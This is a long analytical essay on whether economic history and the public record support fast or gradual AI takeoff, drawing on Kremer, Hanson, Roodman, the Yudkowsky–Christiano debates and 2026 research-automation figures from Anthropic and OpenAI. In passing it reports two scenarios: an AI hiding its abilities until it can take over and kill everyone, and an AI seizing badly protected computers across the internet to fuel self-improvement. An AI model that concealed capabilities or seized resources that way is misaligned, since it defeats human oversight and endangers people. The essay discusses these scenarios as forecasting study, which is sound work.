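| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. The Australians had boomerangs and stone tools with handles. The Tasmanians had neither boomerangs nor tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

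Kremer points out that four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because a bigger region also has more kinds of crops and animals to domesticate. The model fits the numbers less well than the ranking. It predicts about a sixth of the Americas' actual density, and matching the Old World requires each billion people to add 3.35 percentage points to growth, more than six times what Kremer found in the record for the whole world. The test supports a loop from people to ideas and back, but it gives little reason to trust any particular value for the loop's strength, and the forecaster in 1700 needed that value.

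### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist who later debated Yudkowsky about takeoff, described the same history as a series of jumps between three modes of growth, each with its own constant rate (Hanson 2000). Over two million years, world output doubled about every 220,000 years in the hunting mode, every 900 years in farming and every 6 years in industry. The 6-year figure describes industry alone, and the world economy as a whole has grown more slowly.

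Each growth mode was over a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson took this as a weak hint that another mode might follow, with a doubling time measured in days. Two years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he had put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. The history was the same for both forecasts, so the large difference between them shows that such forecasts are very sensitive to how the forecaster fits the curves.

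In 1700 the forecaster could have learned from only one change of growth mode, the move from hunting to farming. If the next mode sped growth up by the same factor, output would double in a little under four years. World output actually took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The four-year forecast is still a better guess at modern growth than either forecast in the first table, but it rests on a single ratio, and the forecaster would also have needed a reason to expect a new mode.

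Hanson's model does offer a way to get some warning. As Roodman explains, the faster modes are present from the start but begin too small to affect the total. Suppose farming output doubles every 900 years, and a new sector worth 0.1 per cent as much doubles every 15. After 75 years the new sector is still only about 3 per cent as large as farming, so it is hard to detect in total output, but someone who measured it separately would have seen it double five times. After 150 years the two sectors are about equal. For AI, the new sector would be the research that AI systems do.

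### Predicting each period from earlier ones

Neither Kremer nor Hanson asked how surprising the industrial revolution would have been to somebody who knew only what came before. Roodman did. His model allows for luck, so it gives a range of possible futures where Kremer's gives a single curve. Roughly speaking,

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s sets the scale, and δ allows for steady losses. B is the elasticity of the growth part with respect to output. Roodman fits the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimates B at about 0.55, so doubling output makes growth about 46 per cent faster. This corresponds to an r of about 1.55 in Ord's equation.

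The model appears to fit very well when all the data are included. Roodman used it to simulate history 10,000 times, starting in 10,000 BC, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. He writes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle ripples" on a suitably stretched graph.

But the data behind this fit include the industrial revolution. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman therefore refitted the model at each date using only the earlier observations. With data up to 1700, about 95 per cent of the simulated paths had lower output in 1820 than the world actually had. He then predicted 1870 using data up to 1820, and 1913 using data up to 1870. Both times actual output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the data now included some of the industrial revolution. If the model were right, the chance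 of output exceeding the 90th percentile at three given dates in a row would be about one in a thousand.

Growth since 1990, by contrast, has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

A forecaster who had a very good curve and allowed for chance would therefore still have been too low three times in a row. A one-in-twenty result in 1820 is not astonishing, and this forecaster would have done better than one who expected growth to stay at 0.2 per cent a year. But the smooth curve through all of history is much easier to draw now than it would have been in 1700.

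### How good the early figures are

The most serious objection to all these models is that the data are unreliable. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that economic history gives less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people had supposed. Many of the early population figures are partly guesses, and some depend on assumptions about how fast population was growing. A regression on such figures may simply recover their compilers' assumptions.

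Kremer and Roodman both rely on an atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had "not often" just pulled numbers out of the sky.

Roodman uses a margin of error of 25 per cent either way for population in 1700, and 75 per cent for the year 1. Kremer's figures imply that population grew by 44 per cent between 1500 and 1700. If the 1700 population was 25 per cent lower than Kremer's figure, the growth was only 8 per cent, and if it was 25 per cent higher, the growth was 79 per cent. The forecaster's starting growth rate could therefore be anything from 0.04 to 0.29 per cent a year, even if the figure for 1500 is exactly right.

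Kremer argues that random errors should hide the pattern, because a population estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too high. He adds that McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population rose after big inventions and then levelled off, which is not his theory, so they had no reason to bend the figures in his favour. Roodman tried raising or lowering all the early output figures together, changing the oldest most, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. These replies make it less likely that the acceleration is an illusion, but they do not supply the accurate growth rates that a forecast from 1700 would have required.

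Hanson's figures have further problems. They come from DeLong (1998), who had to estimate incomes before 1820 from population growth, assuming that the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries had held since prehistory. DeLong also added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejects both steps, the second because goods had been improving before 1800 too. Adjusting only for improvements after 1800 makes the industrial era look more like a jump.

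The starting date also matters. When Roodman begins his series a million years ago, the fitted model gives humanity a 61 per cent chance of never taking off. That chance falls practically to zero when he drops the three oldest figures, which are guesses about people who lived before 10,000 BC. Whether the industrial revolution looks like a lucky accident or almost inevitable therefore depends on those three guesses.

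### One curve or several jumps

Even with better figures, it would be hard to tell an accelerating curve from a series of separate jumps. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full population record, but he could find one when he ended the record in 1960. The result for 1800 therefore depends on whether the test includes population data from after 1960.

Garfinkel considers it plausible that the industrial revolution was a "phase transition", a one-off change from one kind of economy to another. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) provides some support for this from data on productivity, the part of output that more workers and machines do not explain. It finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these increases, percentage growth slows,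 whereas a strong feedback loop would make it speed up. A follow-up, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), finds that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern better than the exponential one.

Many historians explain the break by institutions, such as property rights that let inventors profit from their work. In Kremer's model this would be a rise in g, the inventiveness of each person, and he accepts that this may have happened around 1800. He also suggests that a group of related inventions may have arrived together. Population figures from before 1700 contain no information about a later rise in g, so the forecast would have been too low even if the loop from people to ideas was real and correctly measured.

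If economic growth followed a single accelerating curve, someone with data up to 1700 could have roughly predicted later growth, but if growth came in separate jumps, they could have learned at most that jumps had happened before. The figures fit both readings about equally well, so they give little reason to prefer either.

### How the loop broke

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population data and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The fit was good and continued to look good for some time. The hyperbola in the table passes through Kremer's population figures for 1800 and 1960 and reaches infinity in 2028.

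| Year | Actual population (millions) | Hyperbola drawn in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3,693 | 3,540 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 4,278 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 5,405 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 7,338 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 22,900 |

In 1990, thirty years after it was made, the hyperbolic forecast of world population was off by less than 2 per cent. But the population growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year, and has since halved. Someone who compared only the forecast and actual totals in 1990 would have thought the hyperbola still held, 22 years after the process behind it had changed.

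The link from output to population changed. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. In Kremer's simple model, extra output always leads to a larger population. His fuller model limits how fast population can grow. Once technology improves faster than that limit, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Population growth then slows because people are richer, without any famine or shortage of land.

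Kremer wrote this in 1993, when population growth had already visibly slowed. A forecaster in 1700 could not have learned from the record that population growth slows at high incomes, because almost nobody had yet lived at those incomes. Over the range of incomes then known, richer people had more surviving children, and the data would have supported extending that rule indefinitely.

The economists Oded Galor and David Weil proposed a "unified growth theory" in 2000 that covers both the takeoff and the fall in births. In their theory, faster technological change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Better-educated people then improve technology faster still. Slow changes during the centuries of near-stagnation eventually cause the takeoff, without any outside shock. But to forecast it in 1700, someone would have needed to know how parents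 would respond to faster technological change than any had experienced.

The loop through output continued after the loop through births stopped, because a richer world can still pay for more research and education. But world output also stopped accelerating. On Roodman's figures, it grew by about 4.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, 3.1 per cent from 1973 to 2000 and 3.7 per cent from 2000 to 2019. Output more than quadrupled between 1973 and 2019, which should have more than doubled the growth rate with B at 0.55. Roodman's fitted model still has output going to infinity, with a median date of 2047. He does not expect that to happen, but he thinks growth could still increase enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause.

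### What a forecaster of AI can take from this

Full research automation might restore the link that falling birth rates broke, because an AI company could use higher earnings or better algorithms to run more AI researchers, even if people want few children. If Kremer was right that population growth and technological progress reinforced each other, the case for faster growth after automation is stronger.

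The same history is a reason not to be confident in any particular forecast of that growth. Extending the growth rate from 1700 missed the acceleration. Letting the growth rate rise with the level of population or output correctly predicted acceleration, but the forecasts were too low by a factor of more than three for population and thirty for output. The hyperbola that finally fit the data failed within a few decades because people with high incomes behaved differently from people with low incomes. A good model of the feedback loop would have helped at every stage, but it needed measurements of each link at levels the world had not yet reached. AI research may also have a link that can't be measured in advance, perhaps how much a very large number of AI researchers can do with a limited supply of chips.

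This evidence comes mostly from a single case, because the world industrialised only once. Kremer's isolated regions add a few more cases, but only for the period before industry. People also study the industrial revolution because it happened, and pay much less attention to long periods of slow growth that no takeoff followed. The history of the world economy shows that a takeoff can follow slow growth, but one example can't show how often this happens, so it should change the odds of a fast rather than gradual takeoff only slightly.

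## Which fast-takeoff predictions the record has contradicted

People have made public forecasts about AI takeoff since 2008, and enough time has passed to compare some of them with what happened. "Fast takeoff" covers several different forecasts. Some describe the years before AI does its own research, and part of that period is over. Others describe only what happens afterwards, and no evidence so far can confirm or refute them.

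### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The first long argument about takeoff ran on a blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprinted the posts as a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools good for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

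The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small group of AIs would be an exception.

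Yudkowsky thought the difference lay partly in how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work. He also thought graphs of past growth were misleading. Evolution produced better animals while the process itself hardly changed, and people invented science with the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would also change the intelligence producing the improvements, so he wanted to plot improvement against that intelligence rather than time.

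Hanson replied that this theory ought to fit the past too. If changes to the improver matter most, history's largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson found little sign of that. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, he could match perhaps two to the second group and none to the first. Growth sped up by similar factors with the first humans, with farming and with industry, although Yudkowsky's ranking seemed to require the speedup with the first humans to be much the largest. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into his argument, and that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. The exchange counts slightly against Yudkowsky, but Hanson admitted that the fossil record is poor.

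Hanson expected that, before AI automates AI research, many firms would improve AI together and copy one another, while Yudkowsky thought one project could get far ahead. They disagreed less about the period after automation than people often assume. Hanson extrapolated from past growth that the whole economy would double about once a month, and Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could progress much faster than that.

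Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that this now looks less likely, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying. Gradualists too have made wrong forecasts about the years before takeoff.

### Christiano's test

In 2018, Christiano made the gradual view falsifiable by defining slow takeoff as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts also quotes a second version, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling.

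World output now grows by a little under 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore includes several years in which the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does now, before any year in which it doubles.

The definition concerns the period before the most powerful AI exists. Christiano also expected AI to improve AI and growth to run away after that. He argued that somebody would build an AI that was mediocre at improving itself before anybody built one that was great at it, and that the mediocre one would already be changing the world. According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

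Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between chimps and humans. Evolution produced slightly cleverer animals for hundreds of millions of years, and then a fairly small change produced an animal that built spaceships. Animals have been evolving for roughly 500 million years, and the lines leading to chimps and humans split only about seven million years ago. Alexander calculates that the same share of AI's history, counted from 1955, would be about one year. If a chimp-level AI had little economic value and a human-level AI followed it a year later, there would be no time for the economy to double over four years in between.

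Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. Simple changes could have made chimps much better at science, but those changes did little for a chimp's chances of survival, so they didn't evolve. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products that forgot to set up a sales department and sees sales jump overnight when it finally does. AI companies want their systems to be useful and look for every easy gain, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

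### The dialogues of 2021

Yudkowsky wrote a response to Christiano's essay in September 2021, and the two then argued by chat. Yudkowsky's main scenario for the period before takeoff was that the world economy would keep growing by about 5 per cent a year, with no boom years, until an AI suddenly killed everybody.

He gave several reasons why an advance in AI might not show up in economic output. Regulation can keep a useful product off the market for years, so the world could end before a company with the technology for a proper self-driving car got permission to sell one. An AI that wants to take over also has a reason to hide its abilities until it is strong enough to succeed. Above all, he denied that 95 per cent of the technology gives close to 95 per cent of the effect. For example, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its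 transactions.

Alexander illustrates that last point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about progress on some benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate, the AI transforms society.

Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when an AI that doubled them in a year would already be keeping up. He expected AI to make all of AI research twice as fast at some point. The next doubling in speed might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If each interval is half the one before, all the doublings after the first take only twelve months in total. So Christiano, the leading gradualist, was also describing a very fast acceleration at the end, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about what the world would look like when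 that acceleration began.

Yudkowsky accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one, but he thought the gap might be a month or even an hour. He compared it to the difference between a nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.999 and one with a factor of 1.001. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because a pile at 0.999, given time to settle, multiplies its neutron source a thousandfold, and the counters would clearly show the increase.

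### Five versions of fast takeoff

Fast-takeoff scenarios differ most in what they predict about the years before takeoff, and the record can count against only those that predict something about those years.

| Version | What it implied about the years before takeoff | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small unknown team goes from negligible impact to superintelligence | The decisive project is obscure and earns little | Contradicted for the present kind of AI |
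| One missing insight makes the difference | Little useful general AI until somebody finds it | Contradicted on useful AI, open on the insight |
| Self-improvement runs away well below human level | The runaway starts before AI can do much skilled work | Seriously weakened |
| Progress is gradual until research is almost fully automated, then explodes within months | Smooth progress, with AI doing more and more of the research | Untouched |
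| A different kind of AI arrives later and restarts the question | Nothing in particular about present systems | Untouched |

In 2021 Yudkowsky still thought the decisive AI system might be an odd prototype from a small, unknown team that most investors had overlooked. One of his examples was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which accounted for very little of the money spent on transport. Another was AlphaGo, which about fifteen people at DeepMind built with Google's chips, and which broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano answered that a jump like AlphaGo happens when a large laboratory enters a field previously left to individual programmers, and he expected AI to be far too crowded for that by the time it mattered.

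He was right about the crowding. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the AI blog Interconnects, describes two or three companies that have the best models and the resources to build the next ones. These companies are well known in the field, and their products are already changing how engineers and researchers work. An unknown team could still overtake them, but only with a method that didn't need comparable resources.

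Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* suggested that general intelligence might depend on one missing insight, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when somebody adds the last gear. He based this on a comparison of chimps and humans, and called it only a light suggestion. On the simplest reading, AI would have remained a collection of toys and narrow specialists until somebody found that insight.

AI systems that nobody regards as complete minds already do skilled work, and *Lossy self-improvement* calls today's coding assistants superhuman. Christiano had said he would expect a fast takeoff if the weaker AI systems turned out to be as useless as chimps. They have turned out to be very useful, so the comparison with chimps is now a much weaker argument for a fast takeoff.

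Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he never committed to the simple reading. In the 2021 dialogues he called the generality of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, weirdly shallow. He also said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI was a big deal and nobody had found the deeper generality that humans have. An insight that suddenly supplied it could still cause a jump. AI's current usefulness is evidence against the idea that nothing works until that insight arrives, but it is much weaker evidence about what the insight would do.

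*Hard Takeoff* describes how an AI below human level could set off runaway self-improvement. The AI improves itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over every badly protected computer on the internet, which requires only low-grade reasoning about computer code. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, it would need just five years to make those changes, and each improvement would now run on far more hardware and help produce the next.

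AI companies have in effect been running a slow version of this experiment. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 10,000-fold in about six years, so AI has had more than one increase of that size since 2010. In that time AI systems passed through a wide range of abilities below the human level, and no runaway began. The test is imperfect because the computing power was added over years, people decided how to use it, and for most of the period the systems took little part in improving themselves.

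The design of modern AI also makes it harder to believe that a modest AI could improve itself much by editing its own code. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* predicted in 2008 that the program code of a working AI would be small and already well optimised, and that the mind itself would be a huge network of learned numbers, which is a fair description of today's systems. Rewriting the code would then gain little, because most of what the AI knows is in the numbers. The AI might never understand those numbers, though it might still build a better successor.

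The record has not contradicted Yudkowsky's main forecast in the same essay. He expected the real explosion when AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He added that a chain of improvements might begin earlier. The record weakens this second claim but does not quite refute it, because AI's abilities are so uneven. The same system can be better than people at writing code and much worse at other parts of research, so it is hard to say whether AI is still "well below human level" at improving itself. Another commenter pointed out in 2008 that if the explosion has to wait for an AI that can rewrite a textbook, people might get years or decades of warning.

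Ajeya Cotra's fast scenario has gradual progress followed by an explosion. It implies that until research is fully automated, AI will improve smoothly and do a growing share of the work. Gradualists predicted the same for that period, so observing it should not move anyone from one view to the other.

Whether this version counts as fast by Christiano's definition depends partly on how quickly other industries adopt AI. Suppose AI improves as fast as in Tom Davidson's forecast, which Astral Codex Ten reported. If businesses adopted each new ability immediately, output could complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. If they took several years to reorganise, the same AI progress would produce a fast takeoff.

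Some of Christiano's critics imagine an unnamed "Technology X" that replaces the present approach to AI. Trends in today's systems would then be little help in predicting how fast it would improve, and the field working on it might be small enough for one team to jump ahead. Christiano replied that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, and that in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look quite different within twenty years but rather unlikely within five.

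The record of present systems cannot refute this version of the prediction, so the fact that it has not been refuted is not evidence for it. Anyone whose forecast fails can say that the next kind of AI will behave differently. Even if it does, the history of other technologies gives some reason to expect warning, unless the new method is cheap enough for a private group to develop before outsiders notice.

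### Whether takeoff has started

By 2025 many people thought that the slow progress since 2018 had settled the argument in Christiano's favour. In a discussion on the LessWrong page of the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, one commenter objected that Christiano's own test had not yet produced any evidence. The commenter noted that world output had not doubled in four years and that AI had no discernible effect on it, and argued that nobody could have observed a slow takeoff if takeoff had not started.

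The commenter went further. Christiano had expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. The world of 2025 was clearly not transformed in that sense, so if an explosion came within the next few years, it would be the kind that Christiano called fast. (The commenter did not personally expect one that soon.)

Suppose world output grows by 3 per cent in 2026 and then doubles in 2030 alone. For output also to double over the four years from 2026 to 2029, growth would have to average 25 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029. So anybody who expects an explosion by 2030 and also calls it slow must expect the economy to enter an unprecedented boom almost immediately.

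One person replied that takeoff has begun, under conditions that nobody modelled. Forecasters used to think of takeoff as the time between the first AI with general human-level ability and superintelligence. They did not foresee systems that lack general human ability but can do things most people would once have taken as proof of it. These systems are better than most humans in some areas and are already speeding up programming and mathematics.

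The reply is right that the abilities are uneven, but this doesn't show that Christiano has won. As the commenter answered, Christiano's forecast was largely about AI's effect on society, which can be small even when the abilities are impressive. Someone could believe both that takeoff has started in the laboratories and that it will be fast by Christiano's definition. If both are true, gradualists were right about the technology but wrong to expect a warning from the economy.

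Defining a gradual takeoff by how quickly world output doubles has weaknesses. One published series of world output has two jumps, around the time farming began, that break the pattern of a longer doubling before a shorter one, though Christiano doubts that the early figures are accurate. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that output is the wrong measure because regulation and slow adoption keep it on trend however quickly AI improves. If he is right, a smooth output curve is poor evidence for a gradual takeoff.

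### Could the fast view have failed?

Christiano's main complaint in the dialogues was that Yudkowsky kept saying events would surprise people like Christiano without saying which events. Christiano had forecast that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would be worth less than $10 million a year at first and that its value would roughly double every year after that. He also predicted that assistants like it would make programming much faster long before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years.

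Yudkowsky defended this by saying that his confident beliefs concerned a later stage. He compared takeoff to a rocket that passes through turbulence before it leaves the atmosphere, and claimed to know more about its path above the atmosphere than within it. Such a theory is fine in principle, but Christiano rightly argued that someone who makes no distinctive predictions about the early years should not claim credit when those years turn out well for him. Yudkowsky had claimed some credit by saying that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had refuted Hanson. He also said that AI from 2015 to 2020 had moved even further from Hanson's expectations than he had expected, which he counted as his own mistake.

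The successes he listed do count against Hanson, who had expected more specialised systems and smoother progress. They count much less against Christiano, who expected general systems trained on large amounts of computing power and thought their usefulness would rise gradually. Programming assistants have so far broadly followed the course Christiano described. They began as demonstrations of little practical use, and *Lossy self-improvement* says they are now transforming engineering jobs. The essay also calls that transformation abrupt, so the evidence for a gradual rise is mixed.

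When Christiano pressed him, Yudkowsky named some developments that would count against his view. One was a scenario Christiano had described, in which the AI industry had trillions of dollars of investment, and probably trillions in revenue, before the most dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Investment has since moved a long way towards that figure, but AI revenue is still far below it, so the evidence counts partly against his prediction but has not refuted it.

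Yudkowsky also accepted a test based on growth. If the world economy grew by 10 per cent in a year, clearly because AI had spread everywhere, he would agree that it looked like the start of what Christiano had forecast. The two tried to turn this into a bet, but Yudkowsky could not win it until the world ended. When he asked for an earlier sign of his own scenario, Christiano suggested that AI might meet obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or improve suddenly in a field where people were already trying hard. They stopped for the night without agreeing on either.

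## Partial automation of research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on an early sign of takeoff, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to publish figures on the share of their own research that AI systems do. If the feedback loop started at a particular moment, these figures are the best place to look for that moment.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) has the longest record. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool its Claude models use to write and run programs, in February 2025. Before then, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. The amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day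 as in 2024.

These figures are weaker evidence of automation than they look. If engineers merge eight times as much code and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. Some of that remainder is machine-generated, or is Claude's work that was not counted. Even so, much of Claude's code was probably additional to what people would have written anyway. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic cites it as work that would otherwise not have happened, so the fixes did not save the company four years of labour.

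In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, and did none of it without human involvement. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share Claude led at 1 per cent in March, so nearly all of the rise came within about five months.

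Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models as raters. Outsiders cannot check how those models distinguished collaborating from leading, and the whole rise from 1 to 26 per cent depends on that distinction.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up. In the six months before the announcement, people also stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

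Researchers at OpenAI use these interns heavily. Until June 2026 their total running time was shorter than the research staff's working time, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using the list of research tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' text. This is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because planning would be a small share of the text even if AI did all of it. A decision about what to try next may take a paragraph, while the code to try it may take ten thousand lines.

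### Whether progress has sped up

If AI does much more of the research than it did two years ago, AI should be improving faster. The best public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. On Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Growth sped up by about 90 per cent around April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Epoch AI later estimated 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

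Coding agents cannot have caused the acceleration of 2024, because it came ten months before Claude Code, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. The public index then kept rising at about the same rate while the share of code written by AI grew from almost none to most.

Anthropic also cites the length of task that AI can complete as a sign of acceleration. It used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But this may be the same acceleration that appears in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), quotes Epoch AI's rule of thumb that task length roughly doubles with every five ECI points. By that rule, it doubled every seven and a half months before April 2024, when ECI scores rose about 8 points a year, and has doubled every four months since, at 15 points a year.

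Until the autumn of 2026, the laboratories' own estimates suggested that AI had modestly increased their pace. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5 times or more in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, released that month.

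On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its researchers saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which allows for more kinds of error, is a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

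METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and hiring and other factors accounted for the rest.

This is the first outside evidence that automation has changed the speed of progress at a leading laboratory, but it should be treated with caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several caveats from METR itself. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. Anthropic also had the right to censor confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic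 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and might have welcomed a report that its research was accelerating. METR had no such motive, and Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

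The doubling at Anthropic and the steady public index do not contradict each other outright. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. In the online notes *Epoch AI*, hugobowne writes that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz says that without them, one can argue that the trend did not change apart from a single jump in the spring of 2026, at Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about that jump, asks whether it was a temporary boost or the beginning of a faster trend. The later internal models are evidence for the faster trend. The public index follows whichever company is ahead, so a company that is behind could double its pace for a while by catching up, without speeding up the frontier.

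### The bottleneck formula

The laboratories' figures differ enormously depending on what they count. All the ones in this table come from Anthropic.

| What grew | Multiple | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 | Counts lines, whether or not they were needed |
| Staff's estimates of their own output, March 2026 | about 4 | People overestimate how much AI helps them |
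| Staff's estimates of their own output, October 2026 | about 12 | Casual polls on Slack |
| Rate at which the models improve, since October 2025 | 1.9 | Covers mostly tasks that are easy to check |

The last figure is much the smallest, and exaggeration explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from the parts of research that AI does not speed up. In Scott Alexander's example, research ran twice as fast when AI did half of it in no time. In general, if a share f of the work becomes instantaneous,

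speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI makes the share f only s times as fast, the formula becomes

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose writing code took 40 days of a 100-day research project and now goes eight times as fast. The coding now takes 5 days and the rest still takes 60, so the project takes 65 days, which is about 1.5 times as fast as before. Even instant coding would only make it about 1.7 times as fast.

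Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. Once Claude wrote most of the code, review by engineers became the bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude check every change before it is merged. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time, and doubts that overall progress will keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

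The formula would give METR's speedup of 1.7 if AI did about 40 per cent of Anthropic's research instantly and had no effect on the rest. The speedup would be 1.35 if AI did only the 26 per cent that Claude leads, and 10 if it did all of the 90 per cent that Claude leads or collaborates on. METR's figure lies between the two, much closer to the lower one, as one would expect if collaboration saves some time but not most of it.

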